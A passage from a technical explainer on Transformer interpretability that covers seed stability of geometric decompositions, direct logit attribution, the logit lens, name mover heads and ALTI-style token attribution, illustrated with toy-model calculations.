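Mickus and Vázquez first compared two ways of running the decoder, which they expected to produce different geometry. In forced decoding, the model receives the correct translation so far and predicts the next word. In beam search, the model builds its own translation, and the algorithm keeps several promising partial translations at each step.

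They averaged each term's cosine and norm ratio over the test set at every checkpoint and correlated the two series of averages. The rank correlation was above 0.986 in every case, and the ordinary correlation was above 0.901. They concluded that the decoding method has little effect on the averages.

This result is weaker than it may appear. The checkpoints run from a nearly untrained model to a good one, so any quantity that changes steadily during training will rise or fall under both methods. Correlation also ignores constant differences, so it would be perfect if beam search always gave a cosine 0.1 higher than forced decoding. Two individual translations may still have very different scores.

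### Scores and translation quality

Mickus and Vázquez then tested whether the geometry changes along with translation quality. For each model, they sampled pairs of checkpoints and computed the rank correlation between the difference in a term's average score and the difference in BLEU. They reported the absolute value of the correlation because it did not matter to them whether better models had higher or lower cosines.

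The correlations were often high, so the scores are related to how well a model translates. However, the correlations differed considerably among the three Russian models. For the cosine of the bias term in the sublayer decomposition, the correlation was 0.095 with one seed and 0.413 with another (9.5 and 41.3 in the paper's percentages). The spread is this wide even though the test uses absolute values, which would treat correlations of 0.4 and −0.4 as equal. Two other quality measures gave similar results, although some correlations changed by about 0.1.

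The two decompositions also gave different results. In the sublayer version, the cosine of the target-attention term correlated with BLEU strongly for one Russian model and surprisingly weakly for the Indo-European one. In the token version, the cosine of the target term correlated weakly for the Russian model and strongly for the Indo-European one. These results need not contradict each other, because the target-attention term covers only the attention blocks, while the token version's target term also includes the target words' own embeddings and what the feed-forward blocks computed from them. A claim about "the contribution of the target side" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the method used.

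Sentence-level tests are more relevant to explaining individual predictions. Mickus and Vázquez took 3,000 sentences, chose two random checkpoints for each, and compared the change in the scores with the change in COMET, a quality measure better suited to single sentences than BLEU. The correlations were often much lower than for the whole test set, and judging by their p-values, many were probably spurious. Norm ratios in the token decomposition gave more reliable correlations than cosines did.

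They also compared different sentences instead of two translations of the same one. This often gave higher correlations, but mainly in two of the six models, one of them a Russian model. The other two Russian models often showed no significant relation. A score that tracks sentence quality in one model may therefore fail in another with the same architecture and training data.

### Do seeds matter as much as training data?

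The last test covers whole training runs. For each term, Mickus and Vázquez compared how the average score developed in every pair of models, using a distance unaffected by differences in training speed. If geometry depends on the data rather than the seed, the three distances between Russian models should be smaller than the other 12. In several cases they were not, and two of the Russian models often developed very differently.

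Only half of the permutation tests, which compare the observed grouping with random ones, gave the expected result. In the token decomposition, which relies on tangents, none of the six measures showed the Russian models to be significantly closer to one another, with p-values from 0.222 to 0.503. The successes would therefore be eight of the ten measures in the sublayer decomposition, which gives the scores by component that matter here.

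But the successes are less secure than their p-values suggest. The norm ratio of source attention, for example, has a p-value of 0.002, or about 1 in 455, which matches the number of ways to choose three distances out of 15. The test therefore seems to have shuffled the distances as if they were independent, even though each model appears in five of them. If we shuffled the six models instead, there would be only 20 ways to choose three models and no p-value could fall below 0.05, so six models are too few to settle the matter either way.

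### What the seed test can and cannot rule out

Mickus and Vázquez conclude that a Transformer's geometry is often specific to the model, and that "observations about a specific model need not generalize". They consider the evidence for geometric explanations thin. They also call the difference in geometry between good and bad models mostly trivial, because if every model has its own geometry, any grouping of models will show differences.

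Their results are a good reason not to generalize the 23% for BERT's biases to Transformers, or even to BERT-like models. They are a much weaker objection to using the scores on one particular model, because two models trained from different seeds may translate equally well even if their attention and feed-forward blocks contribute in different proportions. If so, an accurate measure would give the two models different scores.

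The scores could also differ between seeds because training distributes scale differently across the vectors, without changing what the components do. As the example with unequal gains showed, two models that compute exactly the same logits can have different importance scores. Their cosines and norm ratios can differ too. The 2023 experiment can't distinguish such differences in scale from a real difference in the computation.

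Other limits come from the paper's design. The six models are small by current standards, with six encoder and six decoder layers each, and none had reached its stopping criterion when the 72 hours ran out. Most of the tests use averages over the whole test set, which hide differences between sentences. All the correlations concern translation quality, but someone who asks why a model chose "are" over "is" wants to explain one prediction, and a component can contribute heavily to a bad translation as well as to a good one. The paper also standardizes its distances, so it doesn't show whether attention's share changes by 0.01 or by 0.2 from seed to seed, which would matter a great deal to anyone using these scores.

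### Evidence from language models

More recent research on language models has examined other kinds of stability across seeds. The study closest to the 2023 test is *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* by Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026). They trained 26 GPT-like architectures with 7 to 124 million parameters, using 50 seeds for each of the smaller architectures and five for each of those the size of GPT-2 Small. For every attention head in one model, they found the head with the most similar attention weights in the same layer of another model, measuring similarity by cosine over 100 prompts. A head's stability is the average similarity of its best matches.

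Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Even 0.70 indicates weaker agreement than it might suggest, because attention weights are never negative, so these cosines can't fall below 0, and taking the best match raises them. Stability also fell with longer prompts. Training with a different form of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) clearly improved stability in the deeper models and hardly changed the quality of their predictions. The disagreement between seeds in the translation models may therefore depend partly on how those models were trained.

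Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more stable than the heads that write to it, which is encouraging for methods that measure components against the stream. However, they compared heads by the cosine between attention weights and streams by centered kernel alignment, which compares how two models arrange a set of inputs relative to one another and ignores rotations. A higher alignment score doesn't necessarily mean closer agreement than a lower cosine.

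Heads with the same function can also appear in different places in models trained from different seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) searched several versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, for heads that attend to the previous token. These heads tended to emerge at around 1,000 training steps whatever the seed, but their positions varied considerably. Comparing "head 3 of layer 2" between two seeds would therefore make little sense, even if both models contain the same set of functions. Mickus and colleagues use totals by type of component, which avoids this problem.

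Model size may also change how much the scores depend on the random seed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. The study measured only the models' outputs, but if the geometric scores follow the same pattern, small models with unfinished training would exaggerate the effect of the seed.

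None of this research computes the cosines, norm ratios or importance scores of components, and nobody seems to have directly repeated the 2023 test on language models, although suitable models exist. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, which now has ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found language modeling largely stable across them, with some exceptions. Ten seeds per size would be enough to show how much attention's share varies between seeds and whether it varies less in larger models.

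## Scoring a component by its direct effect on a token's logit

The importance score measures how much of the final vector a component supplied, but not which token its output favors. To measure that, we can take the dot product of each component's output with a token's unembedding vector instead of with e.

Here e again stands for the residual stream after the last layer and before the final normalization. Leaving normalization aside, the logit of token w is a sum over the same terms t as e itself:

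logit of w = u_w · e = Σ_t u_w · t

The number u_w · t is the direct logit attribution of the component that wrote t. Ferrando and colleagues wrote out this sum in their 2023 paper on how Transformers use context, and the 2024 primer by Ferrando and colleagues defines the score the same way. In a real model, we use the folded unembedding vector as u_w and divide the dot product by the frozen scale.

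"Direct" means the score counts only what reaches the logit through the residual stream, without passing through another block. If a later block reads t and writes something in response, the effect of that write counts toward the later block's score.

The importance score and the logit score are both dot products of t with a fixed vector, so both are additive. The vector is e/|e|² for the importance score and u_w for the logit score. The logit score measures a component's effect on one token rather than its contribution to the whole vector. It also avoids some problems of the importance score. Moving a gain from one weight matrix to the next doesn't change it, and a component whose output is perpendicular to u_w scores zero, even if that output is very long.

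### Layers, heads and neurons

For a whole layer, the attribution is u_w · (a^l + m^l). For one attention head, we replace the layer update with the head's output, which we can split further by source position:

contribution of position j through the head = α_ij (u_w · W_OV y_j)

As before, α_ij is the attention weight and y_j is the normalized vector at position j. A head can attend strongly to a token without affecting the logit if the vector it copies from that token is perpendicular to u_w. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums these terms over each of two groups of input tokens to compare the groups' contributions to the next token's logit.

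For a neuron with activation n and output vector r (its row of the second feed-forward matrix), the contribution is n (u_w · r). *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) calls u_w · r the neuron's static score for w, because it is the same for every text, and calls n its dynamic coefficient. Ranking the whole vocabulary by a neuron's static scores therefore requires no input text. For one GPT-2 neuron, the top-ranked tokens include "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

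To test whether such lists mean anything, Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of sampled neurons. In GPT-2, the students matched about 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation. For the outputs of whole feed-forward blocks, they matched only 12%, not counting function words and punctuation, so adding up thousands of neurons seems to blur the patterns. The students found no pattern for most of a neuron's top tokens, but Geva and colleagues think the task was hard enough that the students may have missed some.

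Ferrando and colleagues measured neurons on actual sentences instead. One neuron in a late layer favored singular nouns after "this" or "that". For example, it favored "movie" over "movies" after "William described this". Another neuron favored plural nouns after "these" or "those".

### The toy model

With u_A = (1, 0) and u_B = (0, 0.5), the toy model's logits without normalization are 3 for A and 2 for B. They split as follows:

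| Term | Vector | Importance score | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x^0 | (1, 0) | 0.12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a^1 | (0, 1) | 0.16 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| m^1 | (1, 1) | 0.28 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a^2 | (−1, 0) | −0.12 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| m^2 | (2, 2) | 0.56 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | (3, 4) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The first attention block can favor B, the losing token, despite its cosine of 0.8 with the final representation e, because e has a cosine of only 0.18 with u_A − u_B = (1, −0.5), the direction that determines the difference between the two logits. A component can therefore supply a good part of e without helping A at all. Conversely, the embedding contributes as much to A's lead as the last feed-forward block does, although the embedding supplies 0.12 of e and the block supplies 0.56.

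Logits are a better unit for reporting these contributions than percentages of the total. If u_B were (0, 0.7), the logit of B would be 2.8 and A's lead would shrink to 0.2. The embedding would still contribute 1 to that lead, which is 500% of it.

### Why differences are safer than single logits

A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so, as Ferrando and colleagues note in the primer, logits have no absolute scale. (More exactly, they have no absolute zero. Doubling all of them does change the probabilities.)

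Suppose we add (0, 1) to both unembedding vectors in the toy model, which makes them (1, 1) and (0, 1.5). The logits rise from 3 and 2 to 7 and 6. On any other text, the two logits would also rise equally, so the new model always gives the same probabilities as the old one. But the first attention block's contribution to A rises from 0 to 1, and the last feed-forward block's contribution rises from 2 to 4. We can't determine from the model's predictions which set of contributions is right.

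The contributions to the difference don't have this problem. The first attention block now adds 1 to A and 1.5 to B, which is still −0.5 for A minus B. In general, any vector added to all the unembedding vectors cancels in

(u_w − u_v) · t

which the primer calls direct logit difference attribution.

The same cancellation works for more than two tokens if their weights add up to zero. For example, we could compare the average logit of several verbs with that of several nouns. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) applies this to Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model. Its example prompt is "The source has not been checked yet. The appropriate next action is to", with a weight of +1 on "verify" and −1 on "assume". The method then approximates the direction between the two tokens as a sum of learned feature directions. Each component therefore gets a score for each feature, plus one for the part of the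 direction that the features don't capture.

The choice of second token determines what the logit difference explains. A component that favors verbs in general would raise the logits of "is" and "are" by similar amounts and contribute almost nothing to the difference. This is what we want when asking why the model predicted "are" rather than "is", but it would make us overlook the component if we were asking why the model predicted a verb at all. When there is no natural alternative token, we can subtract the average logit of the whole vocabulary, although most of that average comes from tokens that were never likely predictions.

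The method also works for outputs other than token logits. *reward-lens* (2026) applies it to reward models, which give a text a single score instead of predicting its next token. It replaces u_w with the vector that produces this score. To explain why a reward model scores one answer higher than another, the library computes each component's contribution in two forward passes, one per answer, and takes the difference.

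### From logits to probabilities

Component contributions add in the logit difference but multiply in the odds, because the softmax takes exponentials. In the toy model, A's lead of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.73. The embedding multiplies the odds by 2.7 regardless of the other components' outputs, but its effect on the probability depends on which components we have already counted. It raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.73 if we start from even odds, and from 0.73 to 0.88 if we count the last feed-forward block first. If A already had a lead of 4, one more logit would raise its probability only from 0.98 to 0.99.

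A component can even raise a token's logit while lowering its probability. Before the toy's first feed-forward block, the stream is (1, 1) and B has a probability of 0.38. The block adds 0.5 to the logit of B, but 1 to the logit of A, and the probability of B falls to 0.27. Geva and colleagues write that a positive dot product increases a token's probability, but this treats the denominator of the softmax as constant, and the same update changes it. If c_v is the contribution to token v, and p(v) is the probability of v before the update, then the probability of w rises only if

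exp(c_w) > Σ_v p(v) exp(c_v)

The component must raise w's logit more than it raises the other tokens' logits on average, with already probable tokens weighted more heavily.

Geva and colleagues ran a 24-layer GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and looked at the ten neurons with the largest outputs in each feed-forward block. When a block moved the model's eventual prediction into first place, those neurons added an average of 1.3 to its logit. When a block pushed the leading token down the ranking, they added an average of 0.1 to that token's logit, so the displaced tokens mostly lost their place because others rose. Geva and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks work more by promoting tokens than by eliminating them. However, these are single-logit scores, and adding the same vector to every unembedding vector could change their signs, so "promotion" has a definite meaning only relative to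 other tokens.

### The logit lens

Nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 experiment with GPT-2's middle layers. The lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after layer l, as if that layer were the last. Without normalization, the result u_w · x^l is the sum of the direct attributions of the embedding and every component up to that layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the lens as decoding the cumulative state and direct logit attribution as decoding what a single layer added.

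In the toy model, A leads by 1 after the embedding and after each of the two layers. Reading the stream after the embedding and after every block gives 1, 0.5, 1, 0 and 1, so A's lead disappears in the middle of the second layer, which readings taken only after each layer don't show.

Normalization complicates the comparison between layers, because the lens normally divides each state by that state's own scale:

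| State | A's lead before normalization | A's lead after RMSNorm | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| x^0 = (1, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| x^1 = (2, 2) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| x^2 = (3, 4) | 1 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

Each layer adds 1 to both logits. The lead in the last column shrinks only because the divisor grows, not because the layers move the model toward B. Subtracting one lens reading from the next therefore gives a layer's direct attribution only if we divide all the states by the same number.

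The lens is known to be noisy in early layers. The unembedding vectors are suited to the last layer's output, while an early layer may hold information in directions that later blocks have yet to convert. An early state also lacks anything that later blocks add regardless of the text. For example, if the last feed-forward block always added (0, 4), every earlier reading of B's logit would be too low by 2.

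The usual remedy is the tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, describe it as a learned affine map that comes before the unembedding matrix and gives better-calibrated predictions for intermediate layers. With a matrix M_l and a constant vector b_l for layer l, and again leaving out normalization, the reading becomes

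u_w · (M_l x^l + b_l)

The constant b_l can supply the missing (0, 4). We could score a single component in the same way, by u_w · M_l t, but the score would no longer be a purely direct effect, because M_l includes the average response of the later layers. Like the new classifiers in the BERT study, a trained map might also pick up information that the later layers ignore.

Lens readings can contain much more than the model's emerging answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a certain object. At each layer, they used the tuned lens to record only the logits of the top two answer tokens. These logits retained much of the full residual stream's information about the image, including properties the question hadn't mentioned.

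### Heads that copy names

The best-known use of head attributions is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 Small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

"Interpretability in the Wild" measures the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Its average probability was only 49%, because most of the rest went to tokens other than the two names. The logit difference excludes those tokens, as well as the effect of any component that merely favors names in general.

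Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that directly affect this difference. For one head at a time, they replaced the output that the head sends toward the logits with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. The other attention heads kept their original outputs, but later feed-forward blocks could respond to the change. A "direct" effect here therefore includes those responses, which direct logit attribution leaves out.

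Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) greatly reduced the logit difference, so these heads favor the right name. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 increased it, so they work against the right name.

Wang and colleagues then investigated what the three helpful heads do. For each sentence, they took the dot product of a head's output with a name's unembedding vector and compared it with the head's attention to that name. The correlation was above 0.81. The more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, which suggests that the heads copy whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them name mover heads. These dot products ignore the final normalization, but attempts to approximate its effect gave similar correlations.

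Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to one name. In more than 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the two opposing heads, the name was among the five tokens they suppressed most in 98% of cases. Wang and colleagues speculate that these "negative name movers" hedge the model's predictions to avoid a large loss when it is wrong.

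Ferrando and colleagues later got similar results without replacing any outputs. They split the logit difference by head and source position and found large contributions from the correct name in the last layers. The vector at that name's position raised the difference in the name movers and lowered it in the negative name movers.

The attributions identify the heads that write the answer but not the heads that influence where those heads attend. The full circuit has 26 heads, including some that change the name movers' queries so that they attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Wang and colleagues had to trace these with further path patching. Ferrando and colleagues recommend using their method as a debugging tool alongside others, not as a definitive explanation.

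### Recent language models

In larger models, the answer can be spread over many more heads. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts with up to twelve example sentences, each followed by an invented label for its class, such as "foo" or "bar". The model has to label one more sentence. The table shows how much each group of components in Qwen3-4B contributes directly to the correct label's lead, and how the contributions change in a matched prompt with the class flipped. Contributions are in nats, which are the same as logit differences for single-token labels.

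| Components | Contribution to the lead | Change when the class flips |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layers 21–29 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| Attention, layers 30–35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| Late feed-forward blocks | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| All components | +0.68 | −1.33 |

Fourteen heads account for half of the change, and 46 account for 80%. No head contributes more than 0.2 nats directly, so a search for a single decisive head would fail.

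Gao and Gao also checked the sum against the model's computed lead on every prompt. The average error was 0.045 nats. The identity is exact, so the error probably comes mostly from running the model in 16-bit arithmetic. Still, it is about 7% of the average lead, which is enough to make the ranking of small contributions doubtful.

Most of the direct contribution comes from the last six layers, but Gao and Gao's patching experiments trace the answer to heads in layers 21 to 29, and the later heads partly pass it on. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studies sign errors in mathematics, reports a starker case in a Gemma model whose late heads have zero direct attribution, even though removing them changes the lead of the sign the model wrote.

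*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses attributions by source position to find heads that retrieve facts from long texts. Earlier methods, which looked for heads that attend to the answer and copy it, fail when the text doesn't contain the answer in the words of the question. For instance, a head may have to attend to "Eiffel Tower" and promote "Yuki", the name of someone connected with it. Gema and colleagues scored each head by its total contribution to the correct token's logit from the relevant sentence, minus its contribution from an equally long stretch of average surrounding text.

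They then disabled the top-ranked heads by replacing their queries with average ones. In Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 heads reduced the score on a retrieval test, measured as overlap with the correct answer, from 0.401 to 0. Disabling the top 50 heads from the best earlier method reduced it only to 0.292. To test whether the logit contributions were responsible for the improvement, they also ranked heads by attention weights alone, and disabling the top heads in that ranking reduced the score to 0.148. But the two rankings did about equally well in two of the six models tested, and in Gemma-3-27B the one based on attention weights did more damage when they disabled 20 or 50 heads.

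The method scores a single token's logit rather than the difference between two tokens' logits. Subtracting the scores on the surrounding text removes contributions that are the same at every position, but a head that responds to the relevant sentence by promoting names in general would still rank high. Comparing the logit for "Yuki" with the logit for another character's name would distinguish that head from one that promotes "Yuki" specifically.

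## Tracing a prediction back to the input tokens

Suppose a head in a late layer raises the logit of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" by reading the vector at "to". An earlier head may have copied the plural number of "keys" to that position, and the late head may use only that copy, in which case the word "to" contributed nothing. By the middle layers, every position holds information from several words, so a position's score does not by itself measure how much the word there contributed.

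### Logit and ALTI-Logit

Ferrando and colleagues offer two ways of getting from positions to words in their 2023 paper. Both start from the direct contribution of position j through the attention block of layer l, added up over the heads:

g_j^l = Σ_heads α_ij (u_w · W_OV y_j)

The simpler method, called Logit, assumes that position s still stands for its own token in every layer:

Logit score of s = Σ_l g_s^l

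The other method, ALTI-Logit, divides each contribution among the input tokens. Let M_js^(l−1) be the share of token s in the vector at position j as it enters layer l. Then

ALTI-Logit score of s = Σ_l Σ_j g_j^l M_js^(l−1)

The shares at each position add up to 1, so ALTI-Logit redistributes the contributions without changing their total. In the paper's example, the model predicts "time", and the vectors at the second and third positions contribute 10 and 4 logits. The word "upon" makes up 1/2 of the first vector and 1/4 of the second, so it gets 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6 logits. If "upon" is the second token, as in "Once upon a", Logit would give it all 10 logits from that position.

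Neither method divides the feed-forward contributions among words, so both can leave out a lot. In the toy model, the feed-forward blocks contribute 1.5 to A's lead over B, more than the whole lead of 1. Ferrando and colleagues analyzed feed-forward blocks separately. Besides the neurons for singular and plural nouns, they found one that promotes singular verbs after singular subjects in two datasets.

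### How much of each word a position holds

ALTI-Logit needs the matrix M, and the oldest way to compute such a matrix is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020. Rollout averages each layer's attention weights with the identity matrix, to account for the residual connection, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. This averaging gives the residual connection and the attention block equal influence in every layer, and rollout ignores the vectors that the attention weights multiply.

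In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues measured a token's contribution to an attention block by the length of its weighted value vector. In 2021, they extended the measure to include the residual connection and layer normalization. If the normalization's scale is held fixed, the block's output y_i at position i is, apart from biases, a sum of transformed vectors T_j, one for each source position j. The vector for position i also includes the residual connection. The length of T_j measures the contribution of position j.

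Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, gave two reasons to doubt lengths. The transformed vectors point in many different directions, so a long one may have little to do with the sum. And a Euclidean length squares every entry, which lets a few very large entries dominate. They measured how close each vector is to the sum instead:

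c_ij = max(0, |y_i|₁ − |y_i − T_j|₁) / (the total of this quantity over all positions)

The numerator is the closeness measure that Xu and colleagues later applied to feed-forward outputs. Ferrando and colleagues named the whole method ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions).

To see how the measures differ, suppose the five vectors that add up to (3, 4) in the toy model came from five source positions in one attention block:

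| Vector | Share by length | Importance score | ALTI weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.125 |
| (0, 1) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.125 |
| (1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.14 | −0.12 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.5 |

The absolute length of (3, 4) is 7, and (2, 2) is 1 + 2 = 3 away from it, so its closeness is 7 − 3 = 4. The others have closenesses of 1, 1, 2 and 0, for a total of 8. ALTI fails when there is strong cancellation. If (3, 4) were the sum of (6, 8) and (−3, −4), both would have a closeness of 0 and the weights would be undefined.

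The weights for one layer form a matrix C^l with one row per position, and the product of these matrices gives the mixture after several layers:

M^l = C^l C^(l−1) … C^1

In an example with two positions, the second position keeps 1/2 of itself in layer 1 and 3/4 in layer 2, and takes the rest from the first position. After both layers, its own token makes up 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 of it, and the first token makes up 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8. Multiplying the layers' matrices adds up the routes from one token to another, as in a virtual attention head, but each step is a single number instead of a matrix.

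Multiplying ALTI's contribution matrices across layers can assign credit to the wrong word. Suppose a vector (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) from one word and (0, 1) from another, so ALTI gives each word half the credit. If the next head uses only the first coordinate, its whole output comes from the first word, but the matrix product still gives the second word half the credit.

ALTI still did well in its first tests. Ferrando and colleagues ran BERT and two related models on three sentiment datasets and one subject-verb agreement dataset. They removed the tokens that each method ranked highest and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. ALTI scored 0.317 for BERT on one sentiment dataset, compared with 0.223 for the best gradient method and 0.074 for attention rollout. Replacing closeness with vector length cut ALTI's score on that dataset by more than half, even when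 both versions used the same Euclidean measure, so most of that gain comes from taking direction into account. ALTI's rankings were also more consistent than gradient rankings across ten BERT models that differed only in their random seed.

ALTI covers only the attention block. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes Value Zeroing, a score that covers the whole layer. The method sets one token's value vectors to zero and measures how much the layer's outputs change direction. The score therefore includes the feed-forward block's response, but it requires a new computation for each token.

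### Testing the scores on grammar

To evaluate the 2023 methods, Ferrando and colleagues used pairs of continuations of which only one is grammatical, such as "has" and "have" after "A report about the Impressionists". They scored every earlier word by its contribution to the logit difference and checked whether the word that determines the correct continuation, here "report", ranked near the top. They measured this with the mean reciprocal rank, in which a sentence scores 1 if such a word comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on.

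The open language models tested were three sizes of GPT-2, a small OPT and two sizes of BLOOM. The baselines were erasure (deleting a word and measuring how the logit difference changes), the length of the gradient at the word's embedding, and the dot product of that gradient with the embedding. The table gives some of the results for GPT-2 Small. Distance is the average number of tokens back to the deciding word.

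| Test | Distance | Logit | ALTI-Logit | Erasure | Gradient length | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of "herself" or "himself" | 3.2 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| "hated by the teachers" or "pie" | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| "this movie" or "movies" | 1 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| The same with an adjective | 2.1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
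| "Even Danielle also" or "ever" | 3.2 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Verb after a distracting noun | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Verb, most distant subjects | 16.4 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| "Mary" or "John" | 14.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

Averaged over the nine sets of short sentences, Logit scores 0.73, ALTI-Logit 0.74, erasure 0.63 and gradient length 0.55. A random order scores 0.51, so even ALTI-Logit is only 0.23 above chance. The gradient-embedding product scores 0.48, which is below chance.

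Ferrando and colleagues conclude that their methods consistently align better with the linguistic evidence than the baselines do. This is true on average, but the gradient-length baseline does clearly better on the "teachers" and "Even" tests in both GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL.

How much tracking mixtures helps also depends on the test. ALTI-Logit does better than Logit on subject-verb agreement, especially when the subject is far away, which fits the idea that information reaches the last position through intermediate ones. Logit does better on the agreement between "this" and its noun. The gap is as large as 0.87 for Logit to 0.53 for ALTI-Logit in GPT-2 XL, on the version with an adjective and an irregular noun, where erasure also does better than ALTI-Logit.

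### What agreement with the grammar proves

These tests assume that the model uses the word a linguist would identify. If GPT-2 chose "has" because of some other cue, an accurate method would rank "report" low and could score worse than a poor method that happened to favor nouns near the start of a sentence. High agreement is therefore good evidence for a method only if we have separate reasons to think that the model follows the grammar. To avoid this problem, Ferrando and colleagues dropped two sets of sentences in which the model could choose the verb form from a quantifier such as "many" instead of from the subject.

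In the "Even" test, "ever" normally needs something like a negation or a question earlier in the sentence, so "Even Danielle ever leaves" is ungrammatical because a word is missing. A method that divides credit among the words present cannot point to a missing one, so the below-chance scores on this test may be weak evidence of how well Logit and ALTI-Logit work.

The perfect scores for names are also weaker evidence than they seem. The rule counts "Mary" as the deciding word, and the name mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, so a method that follows copied vectors will find it. Both methods treat the attention weights as given, so they can miss the second "John", which causes the name mover heads to attend to "Mary".

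Comparing right and wrong predictions is in principle a better test than only checking whether the explanation looks sensible. In GPT-2 XL, the words that determine the correct form contributed less to it when the model got the grammar wrong. Part of this drop is automatic, because those contributions are terms in the logit difference that defines a wrong answer.

For a German-English translation model, Ferrando and colleagues matched each English word to the German position that added most to its logit, then compared the matches with human alignments of 508 sentence pairs. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 26.0%, compared with 48.6% for attention weights, 41.4% for Kobayashi's vector lengths and 38.8% for distances like ALTI's. For M2M, a multilingual model, it was 27.3%, compared with 96.4% for attention weights. The logit score depends on the English word, unlike the other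 measures from the attention block. It also treats each encoder position as representing the German word at that position, as Logit does, and the low error suggests that this assumption works fairly well here.

### Getting through the feed-forward blocks

Attributing feed-forward outputs to the input tokens requires passing a sum of vectors through a nonlinear function. Mickus and colleagues found with BERT that a single linear map can't adequately replace this function for all texts. But for a given text, we know the input to each neuron, so we can replace the function with a straight line that matches its value at that input.

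In *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, Oh and Schuler (2023) approximate each neuron's activation function by its tangent at the neuron's input value. They multiply each token's part of the input by the tangent's slope and put the intercept in a separate bias term. Mickus and Vázquez adopted this method for their translation models.

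*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) replaces each neuron's activation function f with a line from the origin through the point (z, f(z)), where z is the neuron's input. The line has slope f(z)/z and no intercept. DecompX also divides each bias among the words, in proportion to the absolute value of the bias's dot product with each word's vector.

For the maximum function in the original Transformer, the two lines are the same, and only the treatment of the biases differs. For the toy's first neuron, the tangent gave (1, 1) to each of the two inputs and (−1, −1) to the bias. If the inputs came from two words, DecompX would split the bias equally between them, leaving each word with (0.5, 0.5).

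With smoother functions the lines can disagree even about the sign. BERT uses GELU, which is close to the maximum function but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Suppose one word adds 1 to a neuron's input and another adds −2, so that the neuron receives −1 and outputs −0.159:

| Line | Slope | First word | Second word | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent (Oh and Schuler) | −0.083 | −0.083 | 0.167 | −0.242 |
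| Through the origin (DecompX) | 0.159 | 0.159 | −0.317 | 0 |
| Slope 1 plus an offset | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.841 |

Each of the three rows adds up to the neuron's output, apart from rounding. The last row treats the whole effect of the nonlinear function as an offset, an option that Mickus and colleagues mention in a footnote. Any slope works if the offset makes up the difference. Oh and Schuler correctly call their decomposition exact, but we can't use exactness to decide which split is right.

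Whether to use the tangent or the line through the origin depends on the question. The tangent's slope describes how the neuron would respond to a slightly larger input from one word. The line through the origin divides the output among the words by assuming that each word's share of the output equals its share of the input. Modarressi and colleagues also assume that f(0) = 0 and that f never decreases. GELU does decrease for some negative inputs, but they ignore this because its values there are small. Both methods also hold the attention weights and normalization scales fixed.

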